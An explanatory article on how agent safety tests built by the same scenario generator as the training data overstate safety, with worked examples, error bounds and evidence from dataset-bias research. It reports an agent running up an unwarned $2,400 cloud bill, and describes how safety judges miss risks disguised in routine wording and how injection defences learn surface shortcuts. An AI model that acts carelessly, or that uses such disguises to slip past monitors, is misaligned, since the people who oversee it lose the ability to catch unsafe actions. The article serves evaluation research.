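# Shared scenario generators in agent safety training and testing, and how they inflate results

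## What does it mean for training scenarios and tests to share a generator?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it act, for example by opening files, running commands, browsing the web or sending money. Developers train agents to use these tools safely and then test whether the training worked. Both steps require many risky situations, which developers often have a language model write. If one pipeline writes the situations for both training and testing, the test measures how well the agent handles that pipeline's output. Anyone about to deploy the agent wants to know how it will behave in situations from any other source, and the test score may overstate how safe it will be in those.

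### What safety training and safety testing produce

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little to no human oversight. Ordinary code connects the model to its tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and that code together "scaffolding".

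An agent works in a loop. The user gives an instruction u. At each step t the model chooses an action a_t, such as a call to a file-deletion tool, and the environment returns an observation ω_t, such as a message that the file has gone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAgent*, write the choice as

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | u, a_1, ω_1, …, a_{t−1}, ω_{t−1}),

where π_θ is the model with its trained weights θ. In words, each action depends on the request and on everything the agent has done and seen so far. The full record of a run, with its requests, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and replies, is a trajectory. Harm can sit anywhere along it: an agent may close with a polite summary after deleting the wrong folder four steps earlier.

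A scenario starts the loop and consists of a user request, a set of tools, an environment and a risk. Safety training uses scenarios to change a model. Zhou and colleagues, for example, pair each risky scenario with a safe action and adjust θ to make that action more probable. Other teams leave the agent unchanged and train a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a prompt, an action or a trajectory is safe. Safety testing produces a score without changing any weights. In *SafeAgent* the score is sec@k, the share of test scenarios in which an automatic evaluator flags nothing unsafe over k repeated attempts. Such a score is an average over one particular collection of scenarios, so the same model may score differently on another collection.

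Real accidents are rare, and causing more of them on live systems to get material for training and testing would do the damage that the training should prevent. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulates every tool instead of running it, so that it can create high-risk trajectories without danger. Generating examples also saves money. According to Zhou and colleagues, one generated unsafe example takes about a minute and costs about ten cents. A skilled annotator needs about 0.3 hours, which costs at least six dollars at the US wages they cite.

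Older safety data does not supply enough agentic scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data for teaching good conduct was chat without agentic tool use. The team later had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal comes across an unethical way to reach it.

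### How a generator builds a scenario

A scenario generator is the whole pipeline that writes scenarios: the model, prompts, lists of risks and tools, simulator and filters. *Agent DoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about a family of guard models, describes one in detail. As an invented example, its steps could produce a scenario in which an agent has to tidy a shared drive that holds payroll files.

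The pipeline first draws from a risk taxonomy, a list of the risk categories that a scenario may contain. The taxonomy in *Agent DoG* lists 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm. The pipeline picks one of each independently, which allows 1,120 combinations. It also sets in advance whether the trajectory will end safely, and it draws candidate tools from a library of about 10,000. For the shared drive scenario, it might draw an error in the agent's own reasoning, an action without confirmation, and financial harm, with tools that can list, read, move and delete files and send the user a message.

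Next, a language model acting as planner turns the draw into a plan with a task, a sequence of steps and the exact point where the risk enters. In this example, the folder contains old drafts and a payroll workbook that nobody has opened for months. At the third step the agent must decide what to delete, and in the safe version it asks before deleting anything.

A model then writes the user's message, in which an office manager asks the agent to clear everything stale off the Finance drive before Friday. The request is vague but not malicious.

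No drive exists, so a simulator has to invent one during the run. In *JANUS*, the simulator writes each observation based on the tool's description, the details of the call and the trajectory so far. For the payroll case, it returns a list of nine files, one with "payroll" and "FINAL" in its name. Pipelines differ in how they produce the agent's actions. *Agent DoG* needs finished records for a guard model to read, so a language model writes the agent's actions according to the plan. Zhou and colleagues instead let an agent act until their evaluator flags an unsafe action, then keep the trajectory that led up to it.

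The next step is filtering. Fixed rules remove trajectories with broken tool calls or missing steps, and an LLM judge checks that the story matches the risk in the original draw. About 52% of the trajectories in *Agent DoG* survive. Its filter also requires that the harm in an unsafe trajectory, or a clear path to it, be identifiable and traceable to what the agent did. This requirement is sensible for getting reliable labels, but it tends to remove ambiguous cases, where even a careful reader could not say what went wrong.

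The last step is labelling. In *Agent DoG*, the label comes from the plan, and the filter confirms it. Xiong and colleagues have GPT-5.5 label the finished trajectories. Zhou and colleagues need a safe action rather than a label, so a second model criticises the agent's unsafe choice and the agent revises it until the evaluator accepts it. The payroll scenario now enters the training pool, from which the developer draws safety training data.

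Researchers also use these methods to build tests. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) builds its tests using a taxonomy of sixteen risk subcategories, families of scenarios, expansion by an LLM, and filtering. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses an LLM to write test scenarios, removes those that are too similar to each other, and passes the rest to an LLM judge.

### A held-out sibling

Suppose the developer runs the same pipeline again to make a test, and it draws the same way of failing but a different harm, loss of privacy. In the new scenario, a receptionist at a clinic wants to free up space in a document archive before an inspection on Monday, and the archive holds signed patient consent forms. The tools have different names, and almost none of the wording matches the payroll scenario. The developer correctly calls the new scenario held-out, since it wasn't used in training.

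The two scenarios have much in common, though. In both, the request is polite, vague and urgent, and the store holds a little junk and one item whose name shows that it matters. The agent sees that item in a tool output just before it has to decide. The right answer is to stop and ask, and the same grader rewards it. An agent that had learned only to ask the user whenever an important-sounding document turns up in a cleaning job would pass both. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning one that predicts the right answer in one dataset but has no reliable link to safety itself. It could fail on a real shared drive, which might have forty thousand files, with the payroll in a folder named after someone who left in 2021, and where the deletion might happen through a synchronisation setting that nobody thinks of as deleting.

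Scenarios from a shared generator resemble each other, as the corpus in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) shows. It contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories for detecting prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all of them from a pool of 250 tasks, and each type of prompt contained one worked example. Of the observations with planted instructions, 28.9% name an address at the same invented domain. About three quarters of the trajectories that only look like attacks mention $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain divided the corpus at random into training, validation and test sets. They state that this split measures generalization across trajectories, not across tasks or worlds, where a "world" is an invented user with an employer and contacts.

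### What a training pool and a test can share

| Component | What it settles | What the payroll and clinic scenarios have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Generating model | Wording, names, what seems plausible | The same tone and the same orderly workplaces |
| Prompts | Structure, length, examples to imitate | A pile of junk, one valuable item, a deadline |
| Risk taxonomy | Which dangers can occur at all | Deletion without confirmation |
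| Tool library | What the agent can do | File tools with clear names and descriptions |
| Simulator | How the world responds | Short, readable outputs |
| Filters | Which drafts survive | A danger plain enough for a judge to recognise |
| Grader | What counts as safe | Credit for asking first |
| Human authors | All of the above, through their picture of an accident | A hasty agent and a careless deletion |

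A test can share all, some or none of these with the training pool. Zhou and colleagues built several tests that differ in how much they share with the training scenarios, which were generated with GPT-4o. For one test of 50 scenarios, they used the same method and the same ten risk types, but with Qwen-turbo instead of GPT-4o. For a second, they applied the method to tasks from ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark by other researchers, so the starting tasks were new as well. They also assembled 32 cases from terminal commands that three annotators had identified as risky after interacting with real systems.

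*Agent DoG* changes the tools instead. Its test set, ATBench, comes from the same pipeline and taxonomy as its training data but uses a library of 2,292 tools, none of them used in training. Four models from different families determine the test labels, backed by human annotators. Changing the generating model but keeping the risk types may or may not move a test further from the training pool than keeping the pipeline but changing the tools. It depends on which regularities the tested model picked up in training, and a developer seldom knows that beforehand.

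A same-generator test uses new items from the pipeline that produced the training pool. The term still applies if the developer has replaced one or two parts of the pipeline, provided the developer says which.

Two teams can also share components without working together. Zhou and colleagues took their ten risk types from R-Judge, a published benchmark of agent records, and *Agent DoG* drew its training tools from two public collections. Someone who tests Zhou's agents on R-Judge uses scenarios written by other people, but they cover the same risk types. A training generator can also imitate a test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write training scenarios similar in structure to their existing honeypot tests, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave and record whether it takes it.

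### Why deleting duplicates does not help

Item leakage is a more familiar problem that can also inflate test results. It happens when test items, or near copies of them, end up in the training data. "Leakage" has a broader meaning in machine learning. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts it into eight types, from textbook errors to open research problems.

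Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently but has the same core, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft". Developers commonly remove leaked items by searching for shared strings, such as runs of 13 words or 50 characters, but this search misses items that have been thoroughly reworded.

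A perfect search for copied scenarios, including reworded ones, would remove the leak, but the test would still come from the generator that made the training pool. The search would delete a training scenario in which an office manager wants the clinic's old paperwork gone, because that is the clinic scenario in other words. It would keep the payroll scenario and thousands of others with a deadline, some junk and one precious file. The similarity filter in *PropensityBench* has the same limit. It can keep scenarios from being too similar, but it cannot remove what all of them have in common.

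The payroll scenario could be called a semantic duplicate of the clinic scenario if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. There is no sharp line between a sibling and a duplicate. But a search strict enough to catch siblings might delete most of the training pool, in which case the developer would do better to get a test from somewhere else.

The experiments of Spiesberger and colleagues are a borderline case. They train a model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and test it on both halves, which come from the same source. If scores improve on the unseen half but not on related benchmarks, they call the result "shallow generalization".

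Leakage can also occur when training and test scenarios don't share a generator. For example, a person writes a benchmark by hand and posts it online, and a developer's web crawl then adds it to a training corpus. In that case, the right fix is to delete the benchmark from the corpus.

### In-distribution, independent, naturalistic

Held-out, then, is a weak description of a test. Four other terms say more.

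Data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language researchers test models on new data, gives the formal version. Let x be an input, y the correct output and p a probability. A test is in-distribution if

p_test(x) = p_train(x) and p_test(y | x) = p_train(y | x),

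and out-of-distribution if either equation fails. For agent safety, x is the scenario, or the trajectory that a guard model reads, and y is the correct response or verdict. The first equation fails when the scenarios change. The second fails when the standard changes, for instance when a new grader accepts an agent that moves the payroll file to a backup without asking.

The review also uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that their training and test data differ. This mistake is easy to make with a safety test that uses new tools, because the tools are out-of-distribution but nearly everything else may be in-distribution.

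A test is independently authored if the people or systems that designed and wrote it had no part in making the training pool. Independent authorship does not guarantee that the test differs much from the training pool. An outside team could unintentionally produce similar scenarios by prompting the same popular model with the same published taxonomy.

A naturalistic test uses material from real use, such as deployment records or real commands run on real systems. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) contrasts real chat data with hand-written, synthetic and adversarial prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. In Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent conversations from deployment, removes the older model's reply, has a candidate model write a new one and checks it for undesired behaviour. The situations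 come from users rather than a scenario generator, but if the developer also draws training data from the same logs, the test is both naturalistic and in-distribution.

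## Why can a model pass new items from the same generator and still fail elsewhere?

Testing an agent on more scenarios from the same generator gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate on that generator's scenarios, but it does not bring the estimate closer to the failure rate in deployment.

### What more test items buy

Count each scenario as 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't, a scoring rule called 0-1 loss. Let G be the distribution of scenarios that the generator produces and e_G the agent's failure rate on it. The developer draws n test items independently from G, keeps them out of training and observes a failure rate ê. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use in their proofs, limits how far ê is likely to stray from e_G:

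P(|ê − e_G| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 items, the observed rate is within 4.3 percentage points of e_G at least 95% of the time, and with 10,000 items it is within 1.4 points. The formula does not limit how far the observed rate can be from the rate in deployment.

Suppose that a generator covers 60% of the situations an agent will meet in deployment, and that its scenarios represent those situations faithfully. After training, the agent fails in 2% of the covered situations and 30% of the uncovered ones. A same-generator test of 1,000 items will show about 20 failures, or 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. (The interval is narrower than Hoeffding's because failures are rare.) The failure rate in deployment is

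0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%.

In 10,000 real tasks, the agent would fail 1,320 times, while the test score implied 200 failures. Of the 1,320 failures, 1,200 would come from situations that the generator never produces. Extending the test to 100,000 items would narrow the confidence interval to about 1.9% to 2.1%. That range would be accurate for the generator's items, but the failure rate on real tasks would still be 13.2%.

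### How far apart the two failure rates can be

Let D be the distribution of situations in deployment and e_D the agent's failure rate there. Assume shared labels, meaning that the same behaviour in the same scenario counts as a failure under both. The scenarios in which the agent fails then form one fixed set, and e_G and e_D are the probabilities of that set under G and D. The total variation distance, TV(G, D), is the largest difference between the probabilities that G and D give to any set of scenarios whatever. The agent's failures are one such set, so

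|e_D − e_G| ≤ TV(G, D).

In the example, G and D differ most over the uncovered situations, which have probability 0.4 in deployment and 0 under the generator. The distance is therefore 0.4, and the bound guarantees only that the agent fails in at most 42% of real cases. An agent that failed in every uncovered situation would nearly reach that limit, failing in 41.2% of real cases. The actual gap is 11.2 points, which is the uncovered share (0.4) times the difference between the failure rates in uncovered and covered situations (28 points). If safety training carried over fully to the uncovered situations, the gap would be zero regardless of coverage.

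Total variation has a practical weakness, which is that it counts every difference between the two sources. If a generator always writes dates in one format and real users hardly ever do, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless, even if no agent would ever act on the format of a date. Nor can anyone estimate the distance accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions. For these reasons Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a divergence that depends on H, the class of models that training could produce. For a model h in that class, their bound is

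e_D(h) ≤ e_G(h) + ½ d_HΔH(G, D) + λ,

plus a sampling term when the divergence comes from finite data.

The source error, e_G(h), is what a same-generator test estimates, 2% in the example.

For any two models in H, the probability that they disagree on a scenario may differ between G and D. The divergence, d_HΔH, is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. Suppose one agent has learned to check what a file is for, and another has learned to look for important-sounding names. They behave alike on the payroll and clinic scenarios but differently on a real shared drive, so this pair can increase the divergence. A difference in date format has no effect unless it would make some pair of models disagree. Researchers approximate this kind of divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart.

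The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single model in H can reach. It is large when no model can do well on both sources, as can happen when their standards conflict. For example, a generator's grader might reward an agent for stopping to ask, while a firm that runs the agent overnight counts a stopped job as a failure. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as impossible to estimate. Estimating it would require labelled cases from deployment, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a team with enough of those would not need to adapt a model trained elsewhere.

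The theorem covers models that choose between two outputs, so it applies directly to a guard model but only by analogy to an agent. It also gives poor numerical estimates of error. Ben-David and colleagues tried it on classifiers that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, with clothing reviews as the target. For training data from books or DVDs, the distance term alone was more than one half, the error rate of random guessing. Still, sources that were more distant did produce higher error on clothing. In a setting modelled on these reviews, their bound implies that a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples does best to ignore the source data, even if there is an infinite amount of it.

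### Missing coverage

A generator can miss certain situations entirely, and enlarging the pool does not help if the new scenarios elaborate the old ones. For each risk subcategory, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* gives a language model seven complete seed scenarios, has it write 100 candidates and keeps 60. Across sixteen subcategories, this adds 960 scenarios to the 112 seeds but no new subcategories, since the procedure is meant to keep each scenario within its own. *Risky-Bench* (2026) criticises existing agent safety tests for staying within predefined harm categories instead of starting from all the constraints that a particular deployment places on the agent.

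User reports suggest some of what such lists omit. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) went through 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools, confirmed 547 safety failures and compared them with 185 research papers. More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing and during setup or configuration, a pattern they found largely missing from the earlier literature. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the pricing tiers, and without warning the developer. Six months later, the developer discovered a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

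A generator that puts a visible danger into a tool output would probably not produce that case, because the problem was in prices that the agent never looked up. But we cannot estimate the 40% in the worked example from the GitHub reports, because users choose what to report and nobody files an issue for a failure they don't notice.

Filters that remove ambiguous cases narrow coverage further. In *DRAFT*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) warn of this in AuraGen, a synthetic data pipeline for guard models, because borderline cases are useful for calibrating a judge. They also warn that the generated trajectories may carry patterns specific to the models that generated them.

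### How a model learns a shortcut

The 2% failure rate on covered situations depended on the generated scenarios being faithful. Suppose instead that the agent has learned to react to a cue that generated scenarios have and real ones often lack. It still fails only 2% of the same-generator test, but it might fail in 15% of the real situations with the same risks. The deployment failure rate is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 21%. Adding new risk categories would not close this part of the gap, and adding more scenarios with the same cue could widen it.

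Such cues arise easily because many pipelines decide whether a case will be safe or unsafe before writing it, and use different instructions for each kind. The two kinds may then differ in wording, length or layout as well as in danger. Language researchers call these traces annotation artifacts. For example, a guard model's training pool might be half safe and half unsafe, with an urgent deadline in 95% of the unsafe cases and 5% of the safe ones. A guard that looks only for the deadline would be right 95% of the time. Training works by lowering a loss, usually cross-entropy, and this one cue would remove about 71% of it. Only the 5% of cases where the cue is wrong would still push the model towards working out whether the action would do harm. With three independent cues of the same strength, a majority vote among them would be right 99.3% of the time.

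A same-generator test contains the cues in the same proportions, so the guard scores 99.3% there too. On scenarios from a source where the cues are equally common in safe and unsafe cases, it does no better than chance.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, expect a model to learn a shortcut when a surface feature carries much more information about the label than the intent behind the prompt does. They express this condition with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The condition makes sense if one counts only the information that a model can easily extract, since a phrase is easier to detect than an intention. If one counts all the information, no surface feature can carry more than the intent does in a correctly labelled dataset, because the intent determines the label.

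Experiments by Li and colleagues show that a model can learn to react to where a risk usually appears. They tested models that developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, using training data in which attacks often come late in the prompt. Each test prompt contained two harmless exam questions. Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. The same could happen with agent scenarios if a planner usually puts the danger at a similar step.

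The effect of trigger words varied more between filters. One filter, ProtectAIv2, rejected 53.9% of harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, and 23.8% after the researchers removed those words. Another, Deepset, rejected 87.6% with the words and 86.7% without them, so something else must explain most of its false alarms.

A test with new items can miss a shortcut the model learned in training if those items allow the same shortcut. Developers train models to give the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, priority over the user's text. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) observe that the usual training and test data for this put hostile text only in the user's part. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on such data, then inserted the same sentence, an instruction to ignore the constraints, in either the user's text or the system prompt.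 The tuned model refused 99.8% of requests when the sentence was in the user's text and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to the distinction it was supposed to learn, but a test in the usual format would have shown only the 99.8% refusal rate.

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues found a shortcut based on the type of task and weakened it by adding examples with the two roles swapped. They then found that the model also prioritized whatever was nearest the beginning of the text, so putting a few harmless general sentences before the main instruction cut its success against one attack from 100% to below 50%. They argue that finding and patching shortcuts one at a time is an endless cycle.

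### Stock phrasing

Language models have verbal habits that could serve as cues. The best counts come from poems, which are very different from agent scenarios. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models for *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits varied by family. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", which at least one other family also used as an opening. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, against at most 2% for any other model. If the same pattern holds for scenarios, a test written by a different model would lack some of the cues in the training pool but share others.

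Researchers disagree about how uniform generated text is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that similarity means little without a baseline, and that the study measured none for human answers. It also argues that the study's similarity thresholds cannot distinguish a real narrowing of ideas from the influence of the prompt plus a shared house style. Either would be a problem for safety scenarios, because a narrowing of ideas reduces coverage, and a model can use house style as a shortcut if it differs between safe and unsafe cases.

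### Explicit danger cues

Generated dangers also tend to be obvious. In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) tested how much judges of agent records rely on obvious danger, using a rewriting pipeline called ROME. They took 100 unsafe records from R-Judge and had a language model rewrite each in three ways while keeping its unsafe label. One version hides the risk behind technical or routine language, another adds an ambiguous justification, and the last adds pressure such as urgency or a superior's approval. In one original record, an agent asked to save energy while the user travels turns off the front-door security camera. In the version that hides the risk, the agent puts the camera in "sleep mode" as part of a standard energy conservation protocol.

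A panel of three models had to accept each rewritten record. Three human experts then reviewed all 300 and agreed closely with the panel (Cohen's kappa 0.85). The judges received each set of 100 unsafe records with the same 100 safe ones, so any change in a judge's score comes from the rewriting. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the judge flags).

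| Judge | Original | Hidden risk | Ambiguous context | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 31.5 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 27.0 | 47.6 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.2 | 57.7 | 80.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.9 | 42.5 | 57.1 (46.3 in the appendix) | 43.4 |

Only the hidden-risk version lowered all six judges' scores, from an average of about 60 to about 44. The other two versions had mixed effects and left the average nearly unchanged. A judge that flagged every record would score 66.7, and four of the six scored lower than that even on the original records, so the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 caught only 44% of the unsafe records once the risk was hidden.

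Four later models did better, but they too had the most trouble with the hidden-risk records. GPT-5 caught 71% of these, compared with 85% and 87% of the other two kinds, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 76%, compared with 82% and 97%. Zhang and Zhu give no scores for these models on the original or the safe records, so the size of their drop is unknown.

The rewriting also changed more than the cues. Nearly every hidden-risk record had changes in both the user's and the agent's turns, and a camera in sleep mode is arguably not the same as a camera switched off. In one ambiguous record, a security student wants administrator rights on an isolated test phone for a course project, which many readers would call safe. Where a label is doubtful, the assumption of shared labels fails, and part of the measured drop may come from disagreement about standards. The panel also rated how challenging each record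 was, which favours hard ones. Because the study did not train these judges on R-Judge, its result is evidence that explicit cues make records easier to judge, but not that safety training teaches a model to rely on them.

### Measuring the inflation

The difference between a trained agent's scores on two tests reflects both the effect of training and any existing difference in difficulty. It is fairer to compare safety gains. The safety gain is the trained model's score minus its untrained base model's score on the same test. Optimism is the safety gain on the same-generator test minus the safety gain on an independent test.

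Suppose that in the first version of the worked example, with faithful scenarios, the base model failed in 20% of covered situations and 35% of uncovered ones. Suppose also that the independent test draws situations from the same distribution as deployment.

| | Same-generator test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, share safe | 80% | 74% |
| Trained model, share safe | 98% | 86.8% |
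| Safety gain | 18 points | 12.8 points |

The trained model's two scores differ by 11.2 points, but 6 of those points existed before training because the uncovered situations were harder. The remaining 5.2 points are optimism.

Optimism can come from missing coverage or from shortcuts. To tell them apart, a developer can restrict the independent test to risks that the training taxonomy includes. Missing categories cannot explain any optimism that remains, so shortcuts become the more likely cause.

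The measure is also noisy because it combines four estimates. With 1,000 items in each test, the 95% interval around the 5.2 points would extend about 4.3 points either way if all the runs were independent. Running both models on the same items usually narrows the interval. Optimism may also look large even if training generalized perfectly, because a base model that already scores 95% on the independent test can gain at most 5 points there. Readers can spot this ceiling effect only if the developer publishes all four scores.

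## What did language and vision research learn from test sets made like their training sets?

Vision researchers encountered this problem long before anyone trained an LLM agent, and language researchers encountered it a few years later. Their datasets came from search engines, photographers and paid annotators rather than scenario generators, but the same people usually made both the training and test sets. Test scores therefore had the same weakness as scores from tests that share a generator with the training data.

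### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve object recognition datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. On new images it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Differences in subject matter explained some of this, since some datasets have more street scenes and others more pictures of single objects. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Even the car pictures differed between datasets. Caltech-101 tended toward side views, for example, and ImageNet toward racing cars.

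They then checked whether this affected the models people cared about by training car and person recognizers on each of six datasets and testing each one on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when a model ranks images containing the object above the rest. Car recognizers averaged 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Each dataset counts equally as a test in both averages, so differences in difficulty cancel out, but they can still distort single comparisons. For example, a person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, because two of them were easy for almost any model.

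The images without cars caused part of the problem. Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's own cars but drew the test images without cars from all six datasets. Detection scores fell by 16% to 20% on three datasets and changed less, or rose, on the rest. The safe cases in a guard model's training pool correspond to the images without cars. If they all come from one generator, the guard may learn only what that generator's safe cases look like.

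Larger and more varied collections still have this problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and three huge web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a network named the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

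As a control, they split one dataset into three at random and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorize small training sets but did no better than chance on new images, so the 84.7% accuracy on the original collections must reflect real differences between them. Those differences go beyond traces such as file compression, because accuracy on the original collections was still 68.4% after the researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

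Models also still performed worse when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Liu and He trained networks without labels on six image collections and measured each network's loss on every collection. The network trained on a given collection had the lowest loss on it, while a network trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss. Models lost accuracy even on ImageNetV2, a test set that another team built by repeating ImageNet's protocol.

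Liu and He could not say exactly what the networks had picked up, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) investigated this. Testing whether a model can tell which dataset an example came from has become a common diagnostic. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses on brain scans, driving scenes, licence plates and text. Recognizing the source gives a model a shortcut only when patterns typical of that source also predict the right answer. Language researchers found this happening on a large scale.

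### Answering without the premise

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked for three hypotheses, one for each label. The workers therefore started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, and many scenario generators work in the same order.

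In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right, though the task should be close to impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common label would get 34%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more kinds of text, the classifier got 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label. Words like "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction, and long hypotheses tended to be neutral.

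Some of the habits may come from a single example in the workers' instructions, whose premise was about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment, and clauses stating a purpose were a sign of neutrality. A worked example in a generator's prompt could easily create similar patterns, and probably more consistently, since every call to the model includes it.

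To see whether full models relied on these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into those the premise-blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that difference may reflect ordinary difficulty, because items whose label can be guessed from one sentence may also be easier for a model that reads both. Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem, because it can create new cues. Removing every contradiction with the word "no", for instance, would leave that word mostly in the other two classes.

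Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. Their model, given only the hypothesis, beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses on request. Hypotheses can also predict the label when people don't write them. On a dataset made by applying templates to existing annotations, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%).

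On another converted dataset, the model that couldn't see the premises gained nothing. Each hypothesis in that dataset repeats its premise but replaces a pronoun with either the right noun or the wrong one, so the true and false versions are worded almost identically. This result suggests writing safe and unsafe scenarios in closely matched pairs, but the dataset had only 3,400 examples, so the model may have had too few to learn from.

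MultiNLI also shows how a test set can look independent of the training set when it isn't. Its second test set uses kinds of text that are absent from training, but workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way and with the same habits. The premise-blind classifier scored 52.3% there, only 1.6 points less than on familiar kinds of text, and the best full model lost half a point. Anyone reading those scores would conclude that the model generalized well, but they don't show how it would do on hypotheses written differently.

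*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) examined how artifacts affect models tested on other datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a premise-blind model to guide the training of a full model so that it relies less on those artifacts.

### A test built to break the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, and wrote a test on which this shortcut would fail. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. It gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer called the judge".

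Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it. For each rule, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. The models were almost always correct where the rules gave the right answer, but most scores were below 10% where the rules failed, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right.

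The test was reasonably difficult, with three linguists averaging 97% and online workers 76%. The workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), while nearly all the models' errors were on just one of these two types of example.

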